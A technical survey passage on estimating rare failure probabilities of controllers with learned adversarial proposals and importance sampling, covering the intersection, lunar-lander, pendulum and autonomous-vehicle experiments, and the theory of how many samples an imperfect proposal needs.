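The version that uses tables gives the cleanest result. An agent trained by deep Q-learning has to cross a small grid to a green square, while the adversary controls a block of lava that sometimes moves into its path. The agent fails in about 0.4% of episodes, either by entering the lava or by getting stuck. Xu and colleagues counted a run as converged once the estimate had varied by less than 1% over 2,000 steps.

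Accelerated Policy Evaluation converged after an average of 552 episodes, 35 times fewer than the 19,306 that plain Monte Carlo needed. Its episodes were longer, though, at about 16 time steps each compared with 4. The computation needed for simulation depends on the number of time steps, which was about nine times lower, at 8,884 compared with 78,300.

The saving is larger when the two methods are compared at equal accuracy. Across three starting positions of the lava, the estimates from Accelerated Policy Evaluation had a standard deviation of 4% to 6% of μ, compared with 10% to 13% for plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo would need at least 67,000 episodes to match that precision, or about 30 times as many steps as Accelerated Policy Evaluation used. The method therefore works well on this problem, where the proof applies, but plain Monte Carlo can also solve it.

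### The intersection and the lunar lander

For the continuous version, Xu and colleagues simulated a car turning left across the path of one other vehicle. The controller under test follows its lane at a constant speed and never brakes, and it isn't learned. The adversary sets the coefficients of a formula for the other vehicle's acceleration. In an easy version of the task, where 6.34% of episodes end in a crash, the method did no better than plain Monte Carlo.

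In the rare version, μ is 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. Across five random seeds, the estimates were too high by an average of 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, or 64% of μ, and their standard deviation was 2.88 × 10⁻⁶, about 1.7 times μ. With so few runs and so much scatter, the average error is uncertain by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the results can't show whether the method is biased.

Combining the average error with the scatter gives the method of Xu and colleagues a root-mean-square error of 3.07 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method both gave estimates of practically zero, and their error in the same table is 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. By this measure, an estimate of zero made without any simulations would have been more accurate than the new method. Xu and colleagues describe their method as having a smaller bias than the baselines, which is true here only of the average error, at 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 1.70 × 10⁻⁶.

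The comparison makes plain Monte Carlo look more accurate than it is, though. With 1,000 episodes, about as many as the new method used, a plain Monte Carlo test nearly always gives an estimate of zero. About one test in 590 contains a crash, and its estimate is 590 times too high. Five seeds will almost certainly include no such test, but these rare overestimates raise the true typical error to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 13 times that of the new method.

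Xu and colleagues compare their roughly 1,000 episodes with the 1,762,193 that plain Monte Carlo "may require". Plain Monte Carlo needs that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, but far fewer to match the new method's accuracy. After 1.76 million episodes, its typical error would be 58% of μ, compared with 181% for the new method. It would reach 181% after about 180,000 episodes. For the same accuracy, the new method therefore needs about 180 times fewer episodes. That is a large reduction, but an estimate with so much error is too rough to use.

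The adversary was much better at causing crashes than the predictor was at estimating their probability. By the end of training, 75% of the adversary's rollouts ended in a crash, 441,000 times the ordinary rate. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the adversary is close to the zero-variance rule. At that crash rate, if every crash carried about the same weight, 33 weighted rollouts would be enough for a typical error of 10%. But a high crash rate is weak evidence that the adversary is close to the rule. The cross-entropy method, which they used as a baseline, produced an even higher proportion of crashes and heavily underestimated μ. Xu and colleagues attribute the underestimate to a proposal that concentrated on one kind of failure.

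In all five runs, the learned adversary made the other vehicle speed up at first and then behave almost normally. This seems to match the single-step rule. Once the two vehicles are on a collision course, most disturbances barely change the chance of a crash, so v(s′)/v(s) is near 1 and the rule leaves the ordinary probabilities almost unchanged.

The state in this task may explain some of the scatter. According to the appendix, the easy intersection has a state of 12 numbers that includes the vehicles' speeds and headings, but the rare one has only two, the position of one vehicle relative to the other. A fast car and a slow car at the same spot then count as the same state, although their chances of crashing differ. As with a table whose cells are too coarse, the predictor has no fixed target, because the mix of speeds at each spot changes with the adversary. (A version of the method that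 did use a table failed to converge to the true rate on this task.)

The method had looked better at an intersection where crashes were less rare. In a short workshop paper, *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested it at an intersection with a crash probability of about 0.001. The adversary made crashes 90 times more common, and the estimates varied less than those of plain Monte Carlo.

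A hand-written controller flies the lunar lander, which has to touch down on a pad while the adversary adds a new error each second to the commands for its two engines. The landing counts as a failure if the craft crashes, drifts too far away or takes too long. About 0.13% of landings fail, and the adversary made failures more than 100 times as common. The results table gives a standard deviation of 1.28 × 10⁻³ for the new method and 0.42 × 10⁻³ for plain Monte Carlo, although Xu and colleagues write that their method gives the less variable estimate. The new method's standard deviation is about as large as the failure rate itself, and plain Monte Carlo needs only about 790 landings to match it.

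### Two algorithms from one objective

Corso and colleagues took over the objective of the cross-entropy method. They looked for the network parameters θ that minimise the KL divergence from the ideal proposal q* to the network's proposal,

Σ q*(τ) · log [q*(τ) / q_θ(τ)].

The sum is large if a common type of failure is almost impossible under q_θ, so minimising it pushes the network to cover every type. Accelerated Policy Evaluation, at least in its early version, used the divergence in the opposite direction for its flow, averaging over the flow's own samples. That average can stay small even when the flow leaves out a whole type of failure, because the flow never samples the failures it leaves out.

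The policy-gradient algorithm gets its name from a family of reinforcement learning methods that make actions more likely when they lead to high reward. Substituting q* = pF/μ into the divergence and dropping everything that doesn't depend on θ gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

(1/N) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log q_θ(xₜ | sₜ).

The unknown behaviour of the simulator drops out, and the factor 1/μ affects only the size of the step. Each failing rollout makes all its disturbances more likely in the states where they occurred, in proportion to the rollout's weight. Safe rollouts have no effect. Corso and colleagues also borrow the cross-entropy method's moving threshold so that the algorithm has something to learn from at the start. The algorithm therefore needs a graded score, but it does not need a warm start toward failure.

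The value-based algorithm learns Q(s, x), the probability of eventual failure if disturbance x occurs in state s. Unless x ends the rollout, Q(s, x) is the average of Q(s′, x′) over the next disturbance x′ under ordinary conditions. The single-step rule then gives the proposal, with Q(s, x) in place of v(s′).

With five possible torques, a program can calculate this directly. Suppose the rod leans right and the network's predictions are 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.02, ordered from the strongest push left to the strongest push right. The ordinary probabilities of these torques are 0.016, 0.30, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.016. Multiplying each prediction by its torque's ordinary probability, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, raises the probability of the strongest push right from 1.6% to 40% and lowers that of the strongest push left to 0.02%. For continuous torques, a second network has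 to learn a bell curve that approximates the rule.

This algorithm calculates the average over the next disturbance exactly or by numerical integration, which removes the noise from the single weighted sample that Accelerated Policy Evaluation uses. But it weights each training example by the product of all the ratios so far in the rollout, to correct for how often the adversary visits each state. The policy-gradient algorithm uses the product over the entire rollout. Both algorithms therefore train on weights whose variance grows quickly with the horizon.

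For continuous torques, each proposal in these experiments was a single bell curve at every state, which can't push left and right at once from an upright rod. Corso and colleagues trained several proposals together, drew a fixed number of rollouts from each, and weighted every rollout by its probability under the average of all M proposals:

w(τ) = p(τ) / [(q₁(τ) + … + q_M(τ)) / M].

When a proposal that mostly pushes right produces a leftward fall by chance, the fall gets a moderate weight instead of the huge one it would ordinarily carry, because another proposal often produces such falls. After each batch, the program assigns every rollout to the proposal under which it is most probable, and trains each proposal only on the rollouts assigned to it. One network can then specialise in leftward falls and another in rightward ones.

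### Results on the pendulum

Corso and colleagues gave each method 50,000 rollouts and repeated every experiment ten times. The failure probability is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ with five possible torques and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ with continuous ones. These are the average errors as a fraction of μ, ignoring sign:

| Method | Five torques: 1, 2 and 4 proposals | Continuous torques: 1, 2 and 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.99 | 1.03 |
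| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 0.51, 0.62, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.25, 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.22, 0.18, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.10, 0.14 |
| Value-based | 0.43, 0.35, 0.37 | 0.56, 0.30, 0.34 |

With five torques, the policy-gradient algorithm with four proposals had the lowest error, 0.11. The cross-entropy method learned from the same kind of samples but applied the same distribution of torques in every state, and its error was 0.52. Most of the difference must come from letting the disturbance depend on the state. With continuous torques, a single policy-gradient proposal did no better than the cross-entropy method, because it found only one direction of fall and gave an estimate of about half the true rate.

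The baseline error of 0.99 is partly bad luck. With 1.3 failures expected in 50,000 rollouts, plain Monte Carlo should have an average error of about 0.71. It would need around two million rollouts to reach 0.11, so the learned proposals reduce the number of rollouts needed by a factor of about 40.

They may save more, because the reference value is uncertain. Corso and colleagues took μ from five million plain rollouts, which would contain about 127 failures and so have a typical error of 9%. In the best five-torque result, the average absolute and signed errors were both 0.11, so nearly all ten estimates were above the reference. They varied by only 0.05. A true failure probability near 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ would explain this at least as well as a flaw in the method, and the learned estimate would then be more accurate than the reference.

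The value-based algorithm did worse in almost every setting. Corso and colleagues suspect the cause is its replay buffer, which stores up to 64,000 past samples for reuse in training. Both of the algorithm's networks learned from the same buffer, and each tended to cover both directions of fall instead of specialising in one.

### Pretraining, defensive sampling and baselines

Three further experiments tested changes to the training. Pretraining the proposal to imitate the ordinary distribution lowered the error in ten of twelve comparisons. For the value-based algorithm with two proposals and five torques, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.35. The warm start at the intersection was nearly the opposite, since it began with a wider distribution than the ordinary one. Starting near the ordinary distribution keeps the early weights close to 1, and the moving threshold then shifts the proposal toward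 disturbances that cause failures. Corso and colleagues suggest that a wider start may be better on problems that need more exploration than the threshold provides.

Defensive sampling includes the ordinary distribution among the proposals, which limits how large any weight can get. It raised the error in seven of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in three. One sentence in the paper's appendix says it improved performance, but the main text and the numbers contradict that. The ordinary distribution almost never produces a fall, so most of the rollouts drawn from it are wasted. This happens whether or not the learned proposals miss some of the ways to fall, but the limit on the weights helps only if they do.

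The remaining change was to subtract a baseline, a standard technique that in theory reduces the noise in policy gradients without changing their average. A network predicts the weighted outcome from each state, and the algorithm learns from the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction. On the pendulum, this made every result worse. With two proposals and continuous torques, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.93. Corso and colleagues think the values were too small for the network to represent well, since many were below the failure rate. If so, the network had the same difficulty as the Gaussian process at the start of the intersection task, where a tiny absolute error is very large relative to μ.

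### More disturbances and longer runs

Corso and colleagues report that in initial experiments, both algorithms failed when the disturbance had many dimensions, whereas the pendulum's disturbance was a single torque. They attribute this to the difficulty of approximating a complicated distribution with simple bell curves, and suggest trying other kinds of proposal distribution.

Delecki and colleagues later ran the policy-gradient algorithm on the pendulum and three larger systems, again with 50,000 rollouts and ten repetitions. In the crosswalk problem, the disturbances are a pedestrian's acceleration and errors in how a car perceives the pedestrian. In the collision-avoidance problem, the disturbance is the rate at which an intruding aircraft climbs or descends.

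| System | Numbers per disturbance | Steps | Policy-gradient error | Plain Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 20 | 47% | 81% |
| Crosswalk | 5 | 100 | 41% | 28% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 | 40 | 91% | 54% |
| F-16 | 6 | 200 | 94% | 74% |

The learned adversary gave worse estimates than plain Monte Carlo on all three larger systems. For both aircraft problems, the average estimate was about a tenth of the true failure rate. Delecki and colleagues attribute these poor estimates to the method's variance, which they say prevents it from scaling to long horizons or large disturbance spaces.

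The retest may have used only one proposal. Its pendulum error of 47% is close to the 51% that Corso and colleagues got with one, and far from their 10% with two. Using one proposal can't explain the collision-avoidance result, because missing one of two similar failure types would halve the estimate, not divide it by ten. The number of random inputs doesn't explain it either, since the crosswalk has 500 per rollout and collision avoidance has 40. One possible reason is that each collision-avoidance rollout starts from a randomly drawn encounter between the aircraft, which the adversary doesn't control. If most collisions come from a small share of encounters, most of the adversary's rollouts involve aircraft that were unlikely to meet.

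## How many samples an imperfect proposal needs

A proposal can make failures common and still estimate μ less accurately than plain Monte Carlo, as a learned adversary did on three of the four systems where Delecki and colleagues tried it. The number of rollouts plain Monte Carlo needs doesn't depend on the number of random inputs. With a learned proposal it does, because every input the proposal alters adds a factor to the weight.

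### Scarcity and distortion

A proposal can waste rollouts by failing too seldom, or by producing failures in the wrong proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a paper on rare outputs of language models, write the variance as a sum of these two costs. Let r be the fraction of the proposal's rollouts that fail, and let the relative variance be the variance of the estimate divided by μ². For N rollouts,

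N × relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The scarcity term, (1 − r)/r, is small when most rollouts fail. In the distortion term, χ² (the chi-squared divergence) compares the proposal's failures with natural failures, meaning failures in the proportions in which they ordinarily occur:

χ² = the average over the proposal's failures of [q*(τ) / q(τ | failure) − 1]².

It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor.

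The formula follows from writing a failing rollout's weight, w = p/q, as μ/r times the ratio in the brackets. Over the proposal's failures, that ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1 + χ². Since a fraction r of rollouts fail, the average of w²F is r · (μ/r)² · (1 + χ²) = μ²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting μ² and then dividing by μ² gives the sum above.

For plain Monte Carlo, r is μ and χ² is zero, which leaves the usual (1 − μ)/μ. For the queue with its two probabilities swapped, every failing walk has the same weight, so χ² is again zero. Its r is 0.57, so the scarcity term is 0.75 and a 10% error takes 75 walks.

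When half of all rollouts fail, the scarcity term is 1, and removing it would save only 100 rollouts at that precision. The rest of the rollouts needed depend on χ². The stress test that crashed the self-driving truck in 94.6% of runs has a scarcity term of 0.057, so six runs would be enough if its crashes occurred in their natural proportions, but the high crash rate does not limit how large χ² can be.

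### A sum of normal disturbances

A case simple enough to solve exactly shows what a good proposal can achieve. Suppose a rollout has T independent disturbances, each following a standard bell curve, and fails if

Z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / √T

exceeds 4.75. Dividing by √T gives Z a standard bell curve of its own whatever T is, so μ is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ for 20 steps and for 1,200. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 98 million rollouts for a typical error of 10%.

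Now let the proposal add 4.75/√T to the mean of every disturbance. The mean of Z moves to 4.75 and half of all rollouts fail. The weight is a product of T ratios, but they combine into something short:

w = Π exp(−4.75 xₜ/√T + 4.75²/(2T)) = exp(−4.75 Z + 4.75²/2).

The average of w²F is e^(4.75²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9.5. Divided by μ², this comes to about 6.4, so the relative variance of one sample is 5.4 and the tester needs about 540 rollouts. T has dropped out. A product of 1,200 factors does no harm if the factors are the right ones. (If a sum below −4.75 also counted as a failure, this proposal would almost never produce one.)

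Scarcity accounts for 1 of the 5.4 and distortion for the other 4.4. Natural failures cluster just above the threshold and exceed it by 0.2 on average, compared with 0.8 for the proposal's failures. Many of the proposal's rollouts therefore produce extreme failures with weights near zero.

The number of rollouts needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the number of samples needed with a shifted bell curve grows in proportion to the distance of the failure region, measured in standard deviations. When the failure probability in the example falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the threshold rises to 6.0 and the tester needs about 690 rollouts instead of 540, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs a thousand times as many as it did before.

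They also designed a proposal that follows the shape of the failure region near its most likely point, and another estimator that corrects the shifted bell curve with a quantity whose average is known. Under some technical restrictions, a bounded number of samples is then enough, however rare the failure is. One of their tests is a noisy equation of motion with 4,000 random inputs and failure probabilities down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, so a large number of inputs is not an obstacle in itself.

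However, the tester has to find the single most likely failure, usually with gradients of the simulator, and the boundary between failing and safe inputs must be smooth. Li and colleagues warn that if the point found doesn't dominate the others, the shift can do worse than plain Monte Carlo. A black-box controller seldom comes with gradients or any assurance about the shape of its failure region, so its tester has to learn the proposal from samples, which introduces errors.

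### Stray shifts in irrelevant inputs

Suppose the simulator draws another 1,200 random numbers in each rollout, as many as the F-16 simulation uses, and none of them affects whether the rollout fails. The ideal proposal would keep their original distributions, but suppose a learned one shifts the mean of each by 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too little to notice in a plot.

For one such input, the average squared weight is e^(0.1²) = e^0.01, an increase of 1%. The inputs are independent, so these averages multiply:

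(e^0.01)^1200 = e^12 ≈ 163,000.

The 6.4 in the example rises to about 1.04 million, so the tester needs 104 million rollouts for a 10% error, slightly more than with plain Monte Carlo. Tiny errors in inputs that don't matter have eliminated a more than 180,000-fold reduction in rollouts.

Half of all rollouts still fail, because the stray shifts don't affect Z. Only the distortion term gets worse, so a tester who judged the proposal by its failure rate would think it was as good as before.

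A tester should also expect an error of about 0.1 from a modest training set. The simplest way to learn the shift is to average the inputs over some failures. With 100 failures, the average of an irrelevant input typically misses zero by 1/√100, or 0.1. In general, with d irrelevant inputs and n failures, these errors multiply the second moment by roughly e^(d/n). Keeping that factor below 3 with 1,200 inputs takes about 1,100 failures. The number of failures needed for training therefore grows with the number of inputs, which is a problem because the tester has few failures. Delecki and colleagues describe the variance of importance sampling as growing roughly exponentially with dimension unless the proposal is well designed.

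The problem gets worse when more than the proposal's mean must be learned. As *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021) notes, a full description of how n inputs vary together has n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is 720,600 for 1,200 inputs, and errors in estimating them severely degrade the final estimate. Its remedy is to change the proposal's spread in only a few well-chosen directions. In an example from *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) that used two directions, the error was about the same whatever the number of inputs. This example was favorable because the curvature of the failure condition lay within those two directions.

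A state-dependent adversary uses the same rule at every time step, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer parameters to learn. Delecki and colleagues use two networks, each with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. In each network, the connections between those layers alone take 2,048 parameters, more than a list of 1,200 separate shifts. A mistake, such as shifting an irrelevant disturbance the wrong way in a common state, also recurs each time a rollout visits that state.

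*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) gives a general treatment of the two sets of samples, one for learning the proposal and one for using it. Its bounds separate the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of weighted samples, from the error of the learned proposal, so a tester with an inaccurate proposal can see how the two interact. However, the explicit rates are for proposals built by smoothing earlier samples, and the numerical example is one-dimensional. The paper doesn't give a number for a neural network that steers 1,200 inputs.

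### Inconsistent predictions over many steps

Errors compound differently when the proposal comes from a failure predictor v̂. Recall that such a proposal makes each next state s′ more likely in proportion to v̂(s′) and then rescales, so that one step has the weight

p(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s) = [Σ p(s″ | s) · v̂(s″)] / v̂(s′).

Compare the predictor's value at s with the average of its values one step later:

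c(s) = [Σ p(s″ | s) · v̂(s″)] / v̂(s).

For the exact v this one-step consistency ratio is 1 in every state, because of the recursion that defines v. For a learned v̂, the weight of the step is c(s) · v̂(s)/v̂(s′). Multiply these along a rollout that fails on reaching sₙ, and the predictions cancel in the same way as they did for the exact rule. If v̂ is 1 at failures, what remains is

w = v̂(s₁) · c(s₁) · c(s₂) · … · c(sₙ₋₁).

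A rollout's weight is the predicted value at the start times one ratio for every step. If every ratio is 1% too high, the product over 200 steps is too high by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. At 5%, the factor is about 17,000. If two rollouts both fail after 200 steps, one that passed through states where the predictor is 5% off could count about 17,000 times as much as one that passed through states where it is consistent.

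Such differences between rollouts cause the harm. If every ratio were 1.05 and every rollout failed after the same number of steps, all the weights would be equal. Errors that randomly push the ratio above or below 1 also do little harm, because they mostly cancel. Over 200 steps, independent errors of 5% in either direction raise the second moment by about 65%, and errors of 1% by 2%. Errors that persist along a route are more dangerous, and a neural network is likely to make them because it tends to give similar outputs in neighbouring states and a rollout spends many steps among neighbours.

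As with a predictor of risky starting states, only the shape of v̂ matters, not its overall scale. In the queue, swapping the two probabilities is the same as using the predictor v̂(x) = (7/3)^(x − 10), which overestimates the failure probability at the start by 75%. Yet its consistency ratio is exactly 1 at every position from 1 to 9, so every failing walk has the same weight, and the only loss is that 43% of walks end safely. The scale does matter to a tester who reads μ directly off the predictor, as in Accelerated Policy Evaluation.

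Long rollouts also don't require ever more samples if the errors all lie on one side. Suppose c(s) is never above 1, so that the predicted risk never rises on average from one step to the next. Then no failing rollout has a weight above v̂(s₁), and the relative variance of one sample is at most v̂(s₁)/μ − 1. If the starting prediction is ten times too high, 900 rollouts are enough for a 10% error, whether the run has 20 steps or 20,000. *Importance sampling for a simple Markovian intensity model using subsolutions* (2016) proves a similar result for a process that moves by random jumps. There, the initial value of the guiding function determines the relative error. That function comes from an equation and satisfies a corresponding inequality by construction. Ordinary training doesn't impose such an inequality on a network, which is one reason for the interest in methods that shorten the product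 of weights.

### Counting samples with the KL divergence

The variance can overstate how many samples a tester needs, because it includes enormous weights that almost never turn up. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the KL divergence instead. For a rare failure, the relevant quantity is

L = the average over natural failures of log [w(τ)/μ],

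which is the KL divergence from the ideal proposal q* to the actual proposal q. They prove that a sample of about e^L rollouts is both necessary and sufficient for an estimate close to μ in relative terms.

The full theorem has two halves. With N = e^(L + t) rollouts, for any t ≥ 0, the average relative error, ignoring sign, is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log(w/μ) > L + t/2).

With only N = e^(L − t) rollouts, the chance that the estimate reaches even (1 − δ)μ is at most

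e^(−t/2) + P(log(w/μ) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ),

for any δ between 0 and 1. Both probabilities refer to a natural failure drawn at random. They are small if most failures have a log-weight near the average L, and the threshold is then sharp. If log-weights vary widely, there is a broad range of sample sizes about which the theorem gives little information.

The theorem is easy to check for plain Monte Carlo, where every weight is 1. Then log(w/μ) is log(1/μ) for every failure, so L is also log(1/μ), and e^L = 1/μ, the number of rollouts in which a tester expects one failure. Li and colleagues note that the two probabilities vanish in this case because the log-weight doesn't vary. The bound is too loose to show how many rollouts a given precision requires. Setting e^(−t/4) to 0.1 gives 10,000/μ rollouts for a 10% error, about a hundred times the number needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they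 made no attempt at optimal error bounds. Their theorem locates the sample size at which estimates start to work, and a tester who wants a given accuracy needs more samples than that.

The preprint miscalculates its rare-event example. The event is 90 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the proposal uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The preprint gives the probability as 0.68 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and the required sample size as 1.7 × 10²⁸, which would make importance sampling hopeless on a textbook problem. The correct probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and computing L from its definition gives a threshold of about 5 samples.

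For the sum of normal disturbances, e^L is 4.9, close to the second moment of 6.4. Li and colleagues show that with a flat failure boundary, the ratio of the two counts tends to 2/e, or 0.74, as failures become rarer. The gap is much larger with the stray shifts. Each shift adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to L, so 1,200 of them add 6, which raises e^L to about 2,000 and the second moment to about a million. e^L still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but with half the exponent of the second moment. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) states more generally that a KL divergence proportional to the dimension implies exponentially many samples.

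Neither figure is a good estimate of how many rollouts the tester with stray shifts needs. The log-weight has a standard deviation of 3.6, and e^3.6 is about 36, so the threshold of 2,000 is spread over a factor of about 36 in each direction.

### An exact condition

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failure may become rarer, the dimension may grow and the proposal may change, and ask when the estimate divided by μ converges to 1. Their answer is that it does so if and only if

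w(τ) / (μN) → 0

in probability, where τ is a natural failure drawn at random. In other words, N must become much larger than w/μ for nearly every natural failure. The KL divergence uses only the average of log(w/μ), which a small share of failures with extreme weights can pull up, whereas the exact condition ignores any share that shrinks to nothing. For plain Monte Carlo w is 1, and the condition becomes μN → ∞: the expected number of failures has to grow without limit.

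A single sampled failure with a weight above μN would push the estimate past μ. Such failures may make up a good part of μ, but the proposal produces them so rarely that a typical test contains none, and its estimate lacks their share. For the example with stray shifts, the shares are roughly as follows.

| Rollouts N | Share of μ from failures with weights above μN |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
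| 100,000 | 14% |
| 1 million | 4% |

In a test of 2,000 rollouts, about 1,000 fail, but around nine in ten such tests contain none of the heavy failures, and the estimates from those tests average only a little over half of μ. Beh and colleagues prove that this can happen generally. The number of observed failures must grow without limit for the estimate to converge, but that alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

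They study in depth the case in the example, normal inputs with a flat failure boundary, which they call the hyperplane case. Their proposal is the normal distribution closest to the natural failures in KL divergence, which has the same mean and spread as those failures. For Z, the mean is 4.95 and the standard deviation is 0.19. As the boundary moves outward, L tends to ½ log(2π/e), about 0.42, in any number of dimensions, so the threshold e^L stays near 1.5. The estimate then converges as long as the number of samples grows without bound, however quickly μ shrinks, while plain Monte Carlo needs many more than 1/μ samples. They leave open whether anything similar holds for failure regions of other shapes.

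A tester would have to learn the mean, the spread and the direction of the boundary, and errors in the direction matter most. If the proposal changes the inputs along a line at an angle θ to the correct one, L increases by at least ½ m² sin²θ, where m is the mean of Z among natural failures. With m = 4.95, an error of 26 degrees multiplies e^L by at least 10. As failures become rarer, m grows, so the same angle adds more to L, and L goes to infinity unless the angle shrinks to zero.

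Beh and colleagues caution that convergence doesn't imply fast convergence. They conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough rollouts for both methods to converge. Their proposal has very thin tails. A failure at Z = 6.5 is eight of the proposal's standard deviations from its centre and would carry a weight of about 73,000, whereas no weight in plain Monte Carlo exceeds 1. In the example the variance is infinite, even though 85% of rollouts fail and the KL threshold is below two samples. Only about 0.3% of natural failures in the example have Z above 5.8, so missing them matters little if a tester accepts a 10% error, but the thin tails become a problem if the error must be well below 1%.

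## Long simulations and full vehicles, 2023 to 2026

A rollout's weight is a product of one factor per time step, so small persistent errors in hundreds of factors can ruin an estimate. Since 2023, researchers have tried leaving most steps unaltered, so that most factors are exactly 1, and training the proposal on better examples of failure. Both approaches have produced usable estimates of failure rates in long simulations. Researchers have also used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a whole sequence of disturbances at once. So far, researchers testing controllers have used these models to find failures, but not to estimate how often they happen.

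### Altering only the critical moments

For most of a drive, what other drivers do in the next tenth of a second does not affect whether the tested car will crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, based their proposal on this fact. They call a state uncritical if the chance of a crash is the same whatever the other cars do next. The single-step rule multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by the factor by which that disturbance raises or lowers the chance of failure. In an uncritical state this factor is always 1, so the ideal proposal is the ordinary distribution.

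In their simulator, each surrounding car chooses among 33 moves every 0.1 seconds: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. The ordinary probabilities of these moves come from recordings of real traffic. At every step, a formula called the criticality measure gives a cautious overestimate of the chance that the tested car will crash within about a second. If that chance is negligible, all the cars drive normally. Otherwise the measure is used to select one car and one dangerous move, and a neural network sets the probability ε of that move. The car's other moves share the remaining 1 − ε in their ordinary proportions. The network sets only this one number, as in the method Frank, Mannor and Precup proposed in 2008.

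Suppose a car would normally cut in with probability 0.0001 at some step, and the network raises that to 0.1. The rollout's weight then falls by a factor of 1,000 if the car cuts in and rises by 11% if it doesn't. At 30 metres per second, a 25-kilometre drive lasts about 8,300 steps. Feng and colleagues found that 99.76% of the steps in drives of that length were uncritical, so about 20 steps per drive can change the weight.

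The same distinction helps with training. A policy-gradient method adjusts a network by adding up terms of the form (value of the move) × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a. If every move from a state has the same value c, these terms average to

Σ π(a | s) · c · ∇ log π(a | s) = c · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c · ∇ 1 = 0.

Uncritical states therefore add only noise to the gradient. The training program deletes them and links each critical state directly to the next, so the outcome of a drive passes back from each critical state to the one before it. Feng and colleagues prove that if a share ρ of states is critical, the variance of the gradient falls to at most ρ times its former value, under the same assumption as Liu and Feng's later theorem.

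They isolated the effect of the deletion in a simpler task, where a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for each crash. The deletion removed 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of the steps from the training data. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on what remained, but the same algorithm never made progress without the deletion.

### A reward that can hide crashes

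To measure a crash rate, the network has to minimise the variance of the estimate. Let q_b be the proposal that generates the training drives. The part of the variance that depends on q can be rewritten as an average over those drives:

Σ p(τ)² F(τ) / q(τ) = average under q_b of F(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · [p(τ)/q_b(τ)].

The reward for a drive is the negative of the quantity being averaged. It is zero for a safe drive and negative for a crash, and it is more negative the less likely the crash is under the proposal.

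If the network generates its own training drives, a type of crash that it never produces cannot lower this reward, even though that crash should make the variance enormous. Training can then improve the average reward by making the network stop producing difficult crashes. When Feng and colleagues trained the network this way, the resulting proposal underestimated the crash rate, even though the proportion of crashes rose steadily during training. They also prove that the best q_b is proportional to q*²/q, so the training drives should concentrate on cases that the current proposal samples too rarely. Since q* is unknown, they used a fixed q_b that makes the dangerous move with probability 0.01 at critical moments. The network trained on those drives gave estimates that agreed with plain Monte Carlo.

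### Two thousand times fewer drives

The basic experiment was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway. The tested car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of ordinary drives and in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of drives under the proposal, about 20,000 times as often. Feng and colleagues counted how many drives each method needed before its 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate, a typical relative error of about 18%.

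| Drive | Plain Monte Carlo | Learned proposal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 400 m, three lanes | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times |
| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |

On three lanes, making the drive over 60 times longer reduced the saving in testing by a factor of only about 2.5, which is strong evidence that altering few steps keeps the weights under control. The proposal also worked for a second driving policy without retraining, reducing testing by a factor of about a thousand. The test counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

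On the 400-metre, two-lane drive, the rarity of crashes under the proposal accounts for only about a tenth of the remaining variance. If the proposal had produced crashes in their natural proportions to one another, about 9,300 drives would have been enough instead of 91,000.

Feng and colleagues checked for bias against 234 million ordinary drives, which would contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall crash rate, but not to show that the proportions of several crash types are right. The estimate also depends on the criticality measure detecting every kind of dangerous moment. The average crash in this experiment has a weight of about 0.00005, but a crash that develops where the measure detects no danger keeps a weight near 1. One such crash in a test of 91,000 drives would make the estimate about 70 times too high, and tests without one would give slightly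 low estimates.

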